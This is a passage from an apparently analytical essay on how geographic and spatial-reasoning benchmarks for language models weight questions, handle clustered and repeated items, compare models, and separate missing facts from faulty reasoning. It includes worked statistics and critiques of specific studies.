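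Counting wins still involves weights, because each set counts equally. Three of Qwen3-8B's five wins are on grid pathfinding sets, so merging those sets into one would cut its total to three. A narrow win also counts as much as a big one. Qwen3-8B beat GPT-OSS-120B by only 0.81 to 0.80 on one pathfinding set, but lost by a wide margin on the coordinates of real places. Weighting every question equally would be worse, because three synthetic sets with no real places contain 91% of the test questions, while the coordinate set contains less than 0.1%.

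### Questions chosen to catch errors

Test builders can also choose questions because people are known to get them wrong. In 1978, the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to point towards Reno, in Nevada. Most pointed north-east, but Reno is to the north-west. Stevens and Coupe argued that people remember the relative positions of states and use them to work out the direction between cities. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people assume that Reno is east of San Diego.

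Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same mistake. They wrote seven trap questions, in which the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer, and seven control questions, in which they don't. They asked each question ten times. GPT-4 scored 32.9% on the traps and 85.7% on the controls. Its errors on the controls all came from one question, the direction from Quito to New York, which it got wrong every time. (The paper gives GPT-4's overall accuracy as 55.3%, but two equal groups with these scores average 59.3%. The total was apparently divided by 150 answers instead of 140.)

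The HeiGIT paper, by the same three researchers, used 11 trap questions and 11 controls. The models scored 24% on the traps and 87% on the controls. One trap asks for the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. Canada is mostly north of the United States, but Toronto is slightly south of Portland, and all four models got this wrong in all ten attempts. Another asks whether New Haven or Pittsburgh is closer to Philadelphia. GPT-4 always chose Pittsburgh, which is in the same state as Philadelphia but about 200 km further away.

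The trap score of 24% also depends on the mix of questions. Four models answered the trap questions about states and countries, while only GPT-4 answered the other three kinds, so questions about states and countries accounted for 200 of the 260 answers. Accuracy was 30% on those questions and 0%, 10% and 0% on the other three kinds. If each kind had equal weight, the trap score would be 10%.

The questions that all four models answered also give a small but clear example of a reversed ranking. The last two columns show the results after applying the weighting formula.

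| Model | Traps (%) | Controls (%) | Score with 10% traps | Score with 50% traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 100 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34 | 76 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 80 | 74.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 84 | 76.6 | 47.0 |

GPT-4 ranks first with either mix. The order of the other three reverses when traps go from being rare to making up half the test. These rankings aren't good evidence about the models themselves, since each group has only five questions. Gemini's low score on the controls comes mostly from one question, the direction from Santo Domingo to Miami, which it got wrong all ten times. According to HeiGIT's paper, the study isn't a statistically valid assessment of how these biases affect models.

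So is a model's real ability closer to 24% or to 87%? Neither number measures it. On the controls, the shortcut of comparing states or countries often gives the right answer, so a model that knows nothing else can do well. On the traps, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the same model could score zero, which is worse than guessing. Suppose that a model uses the shortcut on a fraction $s$ of the questions and answers the rest correctly with probability $a$. If the shortcut always works on controls and never on traps, then

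$$\text{controls} = s + (1-s)a, \qquad \text{traps} = (1-s)a$$

The difference between the two scores is $s$, here $0.87 - 0.24 = 0.63$, so $a$ is $0.24/0.37$, or about 0.65. In this very simple model, the gap between the scores measures how heavily the language models rely on the shortcut, which cannot be determined from either score alone.

The calculation assumes that traps and controls are equally hard apart from the shortcut, which is doubtful. On a flat map, the line from Portland to Toronto is only 4 degrees off due east, so "south-east" is a fine distinction. Fulman and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the line between two cities got closer to one of the four main compass directions. Some directions are also harder than others. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) found that all but one of the models did better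 with north, south, east and west than with the directions in between, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet got south-east right 82.5% of the time and north only 61.4%.

Some of the "wrong" answers to the traps are also defensible. The answer key puts Chicago south-west of Monaco because it is at a lower latitude, but the shortest route from Monaco to Chicago starts out towards the north-west, at about 305 degrees. The same is true of Rome to Philadelphia, and the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts out slightly north of east. GPT-4 probably didn't base its answers on shortest routes, but a model that did would fail these traps and pass the matching controls, such as Lisbon to New York.

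A score for judging directions depends on which city pairs the test covers. An ordinary sample of pairs would contain an unknown share of traps. Based on the pooled HeiGIT results, the score would be about 80% if that share were 10%, and 55% if it were 50%.

### Stratified sampling and the choice of weights

One remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the possible questions into groups, called strata, and samples from each separately. Small groups then get enough questions to measure performance on them, and researchers can report a score for each group.

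*MultiGlobeQA* is probably the most thorough attempt at this in geography. Its 46,060 questions cover 201 countries and territories and were generated from 65 templates and three large databases of places. It sorts places into four tiers by country income and three by population density, which gives 12 strata, and draws up to 30 sets of places for each combination of template, database and stratum.

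The questions are still spread unevenly, because a template can only produce questions where the database has suitable places. High-income countries have 40% of the questions but only about a sixth of the world's people. Densely populated places in high-income countries have 6,713 questions, while sparsely populated places in low-income countries have 502.

The mix of question types also differs between income tiers. High-income countries have more questions of the hardest kinds, so their raw scores would be unfairly low. The builders correct for this by standardising the scores. For income tier $j$, the standardised score is

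$$A_j = \sum_{k} v_k\, a_{jk}$$

where $a_{jk}$ is accuracy on question type $k$ in that tier and $v_k$ is the type's share of the whole test, which is the same for every tier. When models answered from memory, eight of the nine then did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 points.

The same correction works between two versions of the benchmark. The smaller version has 5,916 questions and takes at most 200 of each type from each database, so rare types make up more of it. All nine models scored 0.6 to 4.2 points lower on it than on the full benchmark, but their ranking hardly changed. Qwen3.5-35B scored 21.5% on the full benchmark and 17.3% on the smaller one. Reweighting to the full benchmark's mix of types reduced that gap to 0.3 points, so almost all of the difference came from the mix.

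However, standardising corrects only for differences that the researchers thought to include. Even after standardising by question type, the two versions of the benchmark gave opposite results on whether density helps. On the smaller version, models almost always did better on densely populated places than on sparsely populated ones. On the full benchmark, eight of the nine models did slightly worse on densely populated places when they answered from memory.

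Answer format also has a large effect. On the smaller version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash tie at 22.7% when answering from memory. Qwen got 68.7% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 5.1% of the others, while Gemini got 51.8% and 11.6%. They tie only because yes-or-no questions make up about 28% of the test. A larger share would put Qwen ahead, and a smaller one would put Gemini ahead. Qwen's advantage on the yes-or-no questions is not very impressive, since answering "false" every time would get 61.0% of them right.

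Even a perfectly stratified benchmark needs weights to produce one score, and sampling can't determine them. Weighting by population would not suit a navigation app company or an aid agency, for example. The company could reasonably weight each region by its number of customers there, while the agency might care mostly about the stratum with 502 questions, which makes up about 1% of MultiGlobeQA.

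Benchmark builders can at least publish accuracy for each stratum so readers can apply their own weights. They could also report how much the weights would have to change to put a different model first. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, the share of world-knowledge questions would have to rise from 47% to at least 84% to reverse their order, so most people choosing between the two would not need to agree on the exact weights.

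## What repeated places and repeated question templates do to the evidence

MultiGlobeQA's 46,060 questions come from only 65 templates, so they provide far fewer than 46,060 separate pieces of evidence, and the scores are less precise than the number of questions suggests.

A geographic test can ask many questions about one place, put many places into one template (such as "Is X north of Y?"), or run the same prompt several times. How much this repetition matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work from the US standards agency, notes that two models can differ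 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about what models know of the world are nearly always about generalized accuracy.

### Many questions about one place

If a test asks ten questions about each landmark, its average score is still a fair estimate for landmarks of that kind. If it asks more questions about some landmarks than others, the average shifts toward the scores on the landmarks with more questions.

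The larger problem is the margin of error. The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the testers drew new questions. For $n$ independent questions and a share $p$ of correct answers, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way.

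Ten questions about the Colosseum are not independent, though. A model that has seen a lot of text about the Colosseum will probably get most of them right, and one that hasn't will probably get most of them wrong. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions per place, and $\rho$ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same information.

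A test with 100 landmarks, ten questions each and a within-landmark correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ has a design effect of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so its 1,000 questions give about as much information as 182 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points instead of 1.3, and the 95% interval extends almost 6 points either way.

Writing more questions about the same landmarks adds little information. With 100 questions per landmark, the test would have 10,000 items but only as much information as 198 independent questions. However many questions were added, that figure could not exceed 200, the number of landmarks divided by $\rho$. If the builder instead spread the original 1,000 questions over 500 landmarks, two for each, they would provide as much information as about 667 independent questions.

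The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, but data from other subjects suggest that it is possible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions tending to be right or wrong together:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. When the clusters are the same size, this formula gives practically the same result as averaging each landmark's ten scores and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. It uses the results themselves, so $\rho$ doesn't have to be guessed.

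Miller applied it to three tests. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. Solving the design effect for $\rho$ gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The value for landmark questions could fall inside or outside this range. A building's age and its coordinates are very different facts to learn, which would tend to lower $\rho$.

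Clustered standard errors can still be too small when there is little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that both the ordinary and the clustered formulas gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary formula fails for a perfect score because it gives a standard error of zero. All nine models that Luo and colleagues tested had a perfect score on popular landmarks. If there were 40 questions about those landmarks, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from 91% to 100%.

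### Many questions from one template

Templates are popular because they make it easy to produce many questions. UrbanGeoEval generates 54,000 questions from 20 templates. Adding places to a template makes the score for that template more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do with different wording or a different spatial relation. Twenty templates are a small sample for a claim about spatial reasoning in general.

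Because so many questions share a template, even a weak correlation between answers to questions from the same template matters. MultiGlobeQA averages about 709 questions per template. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 36, and the 46,060 questions would provide as much information as about 1,300 independent ones. This adjustment is needed to generalise beyond the 65 templates, but not to measure how models do on those templates.

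Templates can also bias the average, because any fault in a template affects every question made from it. This seems to have happened in *GeoBenchmark*, for which Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues (2026) generated 26,252 yes/no questions and 13,126 three-option multiple-choice questions about 809 wards (small electoral districts) in British metropolitan areas. One question is "Is Dodworth east of Stockbridge?". They tested two small models: Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 55.1% on yes/no and 49.9% on multiple choice, and Mistral-7B, which scored 55.0% and 43.0%.

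Some of the multiple-choice questions include a "hard" wrong option, which Abayomi-Alli and colleagues describe as another ward with the same relation to the same place. By that description, if the question is which ward lies north of Stockbridge, the hard option also lies north of Stockbridge and is a correct answer marked as wrong. Llama scored 40.7% on questions with a hard option, and Mistral scored 37.7%. Both models had the same scores on questions with a single relation, so apparently all of those questions have this fault. A model that knew every ward perfectly would then average only about 50% on them.

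This could also explain why the multiple-choice scores rise as the questions get more complicated. Llama went from 40.7% with one relation to 61.2% with three. (The abstract puts accuracy on three-relation questions below 35%, but none of the detailed results for either model are that low.)

Distance words cause a similar problem. In GeoBenchmark, wards between 25 and 80 km apart are "far" from each other. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, use similar questions about 506 wards, but count anything up to 47.76 km as "close". Two wards 30 km apart are therefore far apart in one benchmark and close in the other, although three researchers worked on both. The standard prompts don't mention the limit. Radouane and colleagues estimated from Llama's yes/no answers that its own limit was about 17 km. Scoring its answers against that limit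 raised its accuracy on distance questions from 62.4% to 70.0%.

The 506 wards yield about 1.8 million yes/no questions, so the average ward appears in thousands of them. If a model misplaces one ward, it could get a large share of that ward's questions wrong. The simple design effect doesn't fit here because a question about two wards belongs to two clusters as well as to a template.

### The same prompt several times

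Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Extra runs average out this randomness and do nothing else. If a model has a chance $x_i$ of getting question $i$ right, and the testers run each of $n$ independent questions $K$ times, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

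The first term comes from the choice of questions and doesn't depend on $K$. In an example from Miller, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited runs cut it by only two thirds.

Real models can be much more consistent than that. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They also calculated that treating the 495 answers per model as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems.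 These figures come from programming problems at a fairly low randomness setting, so geographic tests may differ.

*Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) studied repeated runs with questions about compass directions. One test had 100 simple questions, such as which way you are facing if you are watching the sun set, and the other had 5,760 questions made from templates. With randomness turned down as far as possible, they rarely needed more than three runs for a 95% interval less than one point wide. However, this interval covers only the variation between runs of the same questions.

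They also ran the 100 simple questions 90 times on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the two services behaved differently on those questions, but we can infer very little from it about directions in general. A single question going from always wrong to right 70% of the time would produce the whole gap, and the standard error from using only 100 questions is about 3.7 points for either score.

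The same limit applies to the six runs per route in Luo and colleagues' route experiment, and to Fulman and colleagues' trap questions, where GPT-4 gave 70 answers to only seven questions.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which model is better, and here repetition often does less damage. If two models both find the Colosseum easy and an obscure bridge hard, the difficulty of those places cancels out when one subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Miller therefore recommends paired comparisons, which work out the standard error from these differences:

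$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

For clustered questions, $r$ is the correlation between the two models' average scores on each place (assuming equal numbers of questions). Suppose both models have a standard error of 3.0 points, as in the landmark example. Treating their results as separate tests gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference between them. Accounting for the correlation reduces this to 3.0 if $r = 0.5$ and to 1.9 if $r = 0.8$. A lead of 5 points is significant at the usual 5% level only in the last case.

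Miller's worked example understates the benefit. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, it gives the reduction in variance as a third, but the formula gives a half. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap should then take about 727 independent questions, not 969.

Clustering still matters if one model's lead comes from a few clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For most neighbouring pairs in the ranking, the differences between the two models' scores on questions in the same subject were almost unrelated, with a median $\rho$ of 0.001. But the fourth model's lead over the fifth depended heavily on subject. The $\rho$ for that pair was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions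 needed to detect the gap reliably from 432 to 13,621, more than the exam has. After allowing for subjects, the exam was too small to separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs, up from four. A geographic test could easily have the same problem if one model does well on questions about Japan and another on questions about Brazil.

Comparing many models also produces false differences. GPSBench's 14 models form 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce four or five "significant" gaps on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and three did after it.

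### Leaked questions

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. NIST, a US agency, now tests models on hidden datasets for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Repetition makes a leak worse, because one leaked fact can answer many questions. If a model was trained on the fact that Dodworth is east of Stockbridge, it can infer that Dodworth is not west of Stockbridge and that Stockbridge is not east of Dodworth. GeoBenchmark also uses the same facts for its yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so a leak of one set could raise scores on the other. Suppose a model would score 60% on the test of 100 landmarks without a leak, and one leaked web page covers ten of them. If the model then answers every question about those ten correctly, its score rises to about 64%.

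Neither clustered standard errors nor extra runs correct for memorisation. A memorised answer may well be the same on every run, which makes it look like reliable knowledge.

### Using repetition to check consistency

Related questions help check whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that has only memorised one wording may fail when the question changes slightly, and a model that guesses will often get one of two related questions wrong.

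Radouane and colleagues pair each question $q$ with a partner $\bar{q}$ that has the opposite relation, such as "Is X west of Y?" and "Is X east of Y?". Their consistency measure is

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\text{Acc}(q)\cdot\text{Acc}(\bar{q})$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pair therefore counts only if the model gets both questions right.

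Their best-known contrast mixes two question formats. Llama-3.1-8B got 71.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, while consistency on yes/no questions was often below 26%. Llama's consistency was 48.7% on multiple choice and 25.7% on yes/no, where its accuracy was only 55.0%. Tossing a coin for each yes/no question would give 50% accuracy and 25% consistency, so Llama was barely better than chance on either measure. The multiple-choice pairs also aren't logically linked in the way the yes/no pairs are. The two questions have different wards as their correct answers, so a model can get one right and the other wrong without contradicting itself.

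The yes/no results show why the measure is useful. These are the results for four of the eight models, first when they answer directly and then when they reason explicitly before answering.

| Model | Accuracy, direct (%) | Consistency, direct (%) | Accuracy, reasoning (%) | Consistency, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.0 |
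| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51.7 | 18.1 | 51.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 | 0.3 | 56.1 | 30.7 |

Qwen3-1.7B's direct accuracy looks like ordinary guessing, but its consistency was only 0.3%, so it almost never got both questions in a pair right and must have given the same answer to both in nearly every pair. Explicit reasoning raised consistency for all eight models on yes/no questions but usually lowered it on multiple choice. Radouane and colleagues call explicit reasoning largely ineffective, which is fair only for multiple choice.

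"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because a model that reverses the positions of two towns will answer both questions wrongly and score zero, even though its answers are consistent with each other. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues report the outcomes separately. Llama answered both questions correctly in 14.5% of pairs and both wrongly in 32.8%. It answered "no" to both in 41.0% and "yes" to both in 11.7%. For opposite directions, only "yes" to both is a contradiction, since a model that answers "no" to both north and south may place one ward to the east of the other.

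These four figures imply that Llama got 41% of the paired questions right, compared with 55.1% of all the yes/no questions. So the pairs apparently cover a different selection of questions, or the pairing contains an error. Mistral has a smaller gap (47% and 55.0%), so its 21.0% for getting both questions in a pair right is also hard to compare with its overall accuracy.

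## Separating missing facts from faulty reasoning in text questions

Paired questions can show that a model contradicts itself, but they don't show why. If Llama-3.1-8B puts Dodworth on the wrong side of Stockbridge, it may have learned the wrong locations for the wards, or it may have the right locations but compare them incorrectly. A developer could fix wrong locations by connecting the model to a map database, but that would do little to fix faulty comparisons.

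### Why one score cannot identify the cause

Let $k$ be the chance that a model knows every fact a question needs, and $r$ the chance that it reasons correctly once it has those facts. If guessing never works, its accuracy is

$$A = k \times r$$

A model with $k = 0.6$ and $r = 0.8$ gets 48% of the questions right, and so does a model with $k = 0.8$ and $r = 0.6$. Given all the facts, the first would score 80% and the second only 60%. The 48% score can't be used to distinguish them, because it fits any value of $k$ from 0.48 to 1. Asking more questions of the same kind narrows the margin of error around 48% but doesn't meaningfully narrow this range.

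Guessing adds more unknowns:

$$A = kr + k(1-r)\,g_r + (1-k)\,g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the chance of a right answer without the facts, and $g_r$ is the chance of one after bad reasoning. If both are 0.25, as in blind guessing among four options, the two models score 61% each. But a model that lacks the facts or reasons badly rarely guesses blindly. A name like the Station Grill can reveal the answer, and a plausible wrong option can make a half-informed model score below chance.

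In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument. They call accuracy on final answers an "underdetermined proxy for reasoning", because a model can reach a right answer by reproducing text it has seen, by association, or by working through intermediate steps. They recommend also marking whether the written steps are valid and whether they reflect how the model got its answer.

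Researchers can easily skip this problem by assuming a value for $k$. In *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 160 questions about how US states and time zones overlap, touch or contain one another. They supplied no facts, arguing that sources such as Wikipedia cover states and time zones so well that the models must know enough about them. They concluded that the models are limited by core reasoning power, not just by a lack of external data. But they didn't check separately whether the models knew where the time zone boundaries run.

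Some of their results do point towards faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 66.9% and DeepSeek-Chat 27.5% on the plain questions, and Xie and colleagues say that reasoning models share their basic training text with ordinary ones. The two probably had much the same facts available, although longer reasoning may also help a model recall a boundary. Some errors may also come from vocabulary. The test distinguishes "covers" from "contains" by whether the boundaries touch, and models often mixed up the two, which could happen even if they knew the geography perfectly.

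A more direct approach is a facts-supplied test, whose prompt contains every place fact that the answer needs, so $k$ should be 1 and the score should depend on $r$. With four options and blind guessing, the first model above would score 85% on such a test and the second 70%. Correcting the first model's two scores for guessing gives $(0.85 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.8$ with the facts and $(0.61 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.48$ without them. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives $k = 0.6$. This works only if the questions are otherwise the same, the model reasons equally well about places it didn't know, and it uses the facts in the prompt.

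### UrbanGeoEval's two modules

*UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to test knowledge and reasoning separately. It starts from much the same problem as the question about the restaurant nearest the station.

The knowledge module has about 54,000 multiple-choice questions on 18 cities, generated from OpenStreetMap with 20 templates. The templates fall into six groups: single places, areas, roads, types of place, comparisons between areas, and surroundings. Many of the wrong options are near misses. Wrong addresses belong to other places within 500 metres, and wrong coordinates are roughly a kilometre from the right point. Wrong road lengths are a tenth of the true length, twice it and three times it.

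These recipes give away some answers. The true length of any road over 100 metres is always the second-shortest option, and the true coordinates always lie in the middle of the wrong ones. The models don't seem to use these patterns. Across nine cities, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.5% on the coordinate questions, where a blind guess among five options would get 20%. The usual correction for guessing doesn't work here, because subtracting 20% would give the model a negative score.

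The reasoning module has 3,148 open-ended questions of seven kinds. The simpler kinds ask for a distance, a direction or the relation between two roads or areas. The others ask for the best order in which to visit several places, a traveller's likely destination, driving directions, or a recommendation such as where to have lunch. Fifteen annotators collected the scenarios from travel forums, map services and similar sources. The prompts describe places by their coordinates, roads as chains of points, and areas as rings of four to ten points, so in principle the model does not need to recall facts about the city.

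Each response gets a mark out of 10 for the answer and a mark out of 15 or 20 for the reasoning. A program marks most of the answers. It takes off one point for each kilometre of error in a distance and a quarter of a point for each degree of error in a direction, plus two points for the wrong compass name. For a visiting order, it takes off two points for each place in the wrong position. GPT-4o uses a detailed marking guide to mark all the reasoning, as well as the answers for driving directions and recommendations. Bao and colleagues add the two marks and convert the total to a percentage.

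The knowledge results cover only five models, which finish in the same order on the reasoning module. GPT-4o ranks first on knowledge with 54.59% and eighth of 18 on reasoning with 74.3%, but the seven models that beat it on reasoning have no knowledge results. The difference in rank therefore does not show that GPT-4o is weaker at reasoning than at knowledge.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) |
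|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 55.2 |

In these results, no model is better than another at recalling facts but worse at reasoning. Such models may well exist, but showing this would require knowledge scores for models like o3-mini and Qwen3-32B.

The reasoning totals also need some care, because the judge's mark for the model's working makes up at least 60% of each. On direction questions, GPT-4o earned 11.68 out of 15 for its reasoning but 1.80 out of 10 for its answers. Its answers alone earned an average of 61% across the seven tasks.

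### What the modules can and cannot diagnose

Suppose GPT-4o gets a question about the nearest restaurant wrong. It is hard to tell why from its two module scores, because neither module includes that question in another form. The knowledge module might have a question about land use in an area of Tokyo, and the reasoning module one about a drive across Seattle, which isn't one of the 18 cities. The question formats also differ, so multiplying the two scores wouldn't predict accuracy on any particular kind of question.

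The knowledge module tests reasoning as well as recall. One template names two places and asks for the distance between them, so the model has to recall both positions and then calculate. Another asks for the nearest place of interest. It belongs to the surroundings group, where the five models averaged 24.9%, about what guessing would give with four options, and a score at that level can't show whether a model knows a little or nothing.

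Bao and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low scores on some Asian cities to skewed training data. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o scored 36.9% on New Delhi, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B (40.5%), and Llama-3.1-8B did better on Cairo than on New York. If missing facts were the whole explanation, the pattern would probably be more consistent.

The benchmark allows one fairly direct comparison, because a second version of the distance template adds surrounding context as a hint. In San Francisco, the hint raised GPT-4o's score from 20% to 68% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 32.7% to 54.7%. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 15.3% to 16.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.0% to 27.3%. Over nine cities, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.9% without the hint and 27.1% with it. GPT-4o's errors therefore seem to come largely from facts it lacked or failed to recall. The two smallest models apparently couldn't use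 the extra information, so the experiment gives almost no evidence of what they knew.

Marking the reasoning could in principle locate individual errors, as Nwadike and colleagues suggest. The judge's total scores look reasonable: on 90 responses, they correlated at 0.86 with the combined scores of three experts, whose own scores correlated at 0.81 with one another. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B as judge hardly changed the ranking of 15 models. But a judge can give a reasonable total score and still misidentify the mistake, as happens in several of the published examples.

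In one example, a parent in Washington wants the most popular educational museum within 600 metres. The model recommends the National Children's Museum and gives its distance as 375 metres, but the coordinates in the prompt put it about 1.5 km away. The judge gave full marks for the distances and blamed the error on how the model weighed popularity against hands-on exhibits.

In another question, the model had to order five sights in London. It correctly picked London Bridge as the farthest from the start but gave the distance as 3.11 km. The judge also named London Bridge, yet it deducted two of the three marks for identifying the farthest place and gave the distance as 2.79 km. Calculated from the bearings in the prompt, the distance is about 2.5 km. The model's final answer repeated the order in which the prompt listed the sights. That route is about 50% longer than the best one, but the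 answer still earned 6 out of 10.

The answer key can also reward recall in a test meant to exclude it. One question gives points along Central Park West and a rough outline of Central Park, then asks whether the road passes through the park, touches it or lies outside. The real road runs along the park's edge, so the correct answer in the key is "touch". But the outline is so simplified that the road crosses it, and some of the road's points lie up to about 10 metres inside it. The model answered "passes through" and got 0 out of 10 for the answer and 11 out of 15 for its working, which contained a separate mistake. A model that ignored the coordinates and remembered a map of Manhattan would have got the answer right. Bao and colleagues had a quality team inspect every record, then accepted a batch if at least 90% of a 15% sample was accurate, so some faulty items probably remain.

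They also conclude that failures on complex tasks often stem from weak basic skills, because models that score high on one task tend to score high on others. The correlation between direction and planning (the visiting-order task) is 0.93 across the 18 models, and they infer that judging direction is crucial for planning. But models that are better in general, or better at arithmetic, would do well on both tasks even if neither skill depended on the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on direction answers (6.53 against 3.24 out of 10) but slightly lower on planning (4.35 against 4.48). The London question supplies the bearings, so it doesn't disadvantage a model that can't compute them from coordinates. A better test would be to train a model on directions alone and see whether its planning improved.

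### Adding coordinates to the same questions

Truong and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a cleaner design. They took existing questions, added the coordinates of the places mentioned, and compared GPT-4.1's answers with and without them. Because the questions are otherwise the same, differences in difficulty or topic can't explain a change in the score.

The first set came from 200 questions in MapEval, the benchmark of map-based questions, and kept the 66 for which Google Maps could find every place. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.8%, which is four more right answers. The largest reported gain was 9.1 points, in trip planning, but that is one question out of 11.

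Truong and colleagues describe the second set as 22 questions about the direction from one city to another. It is designed to expose biases and includes Fulman and colleagues' comparison of Portland with Toronto. The number of right answers rose from nine to 14, a gain of 22.7 percentage points.

| Type of bias | Questions | Right without coordinates | Right with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (judging cities by their states or countries) | 10 | 7 | 10 |
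| Alignment (assuming places line up with the compass) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Proximity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neither gain is statistically significant by itself. Even if no answer went from right to wrong, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, and five would 6.25% of the time. Together, the two sets are decent evidence that coordinates helped GPT-4.1, but they give little indication of how much.

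When the prompt gives the latitudes of Portland (45.5 degrees) and Toronto (43.7 degrees), GPT-4.1 only has to identify the larger number. It can evidently do that, so its errors without coordinates weren't due to an inability to compare positions. They may not have been due to missing facts either. The model could probably have given a good latitude for both cities if asked, and may have relied on "Canada is north of the United States" because nothing in the prompt called for latitudes. One could check this by asking the model to write down the coordinates from memory before answering. If that helped as much as supplying them, the model already had the facts.

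The two types that stayed at 0% are harder to explain. Truong and colleagues suggest that these errors reflect deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but a fault in the format or the marking seems at least as likely. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% on their task of computing bearings from coordinates, so it can usually work out a direction once it has the coordinates. The question set also appears to be the one from HeiGIT's paper, which has 11 traps and 11 easier controls. If so, about half of the eight questions in these two types are controls, and GPT-4.1 failed those too. Reading its eight answers would probably show which explanation is right.

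### Reading and arithmetic errors

Supplying facts removes one cause of error and brings in others. The model has to find the right numbers in the prompt, and it often has to calculate with them. A more realistic formula for the score on a facts-supplied test, again ignoring guesses, is

$$S = u \times r \times c$$

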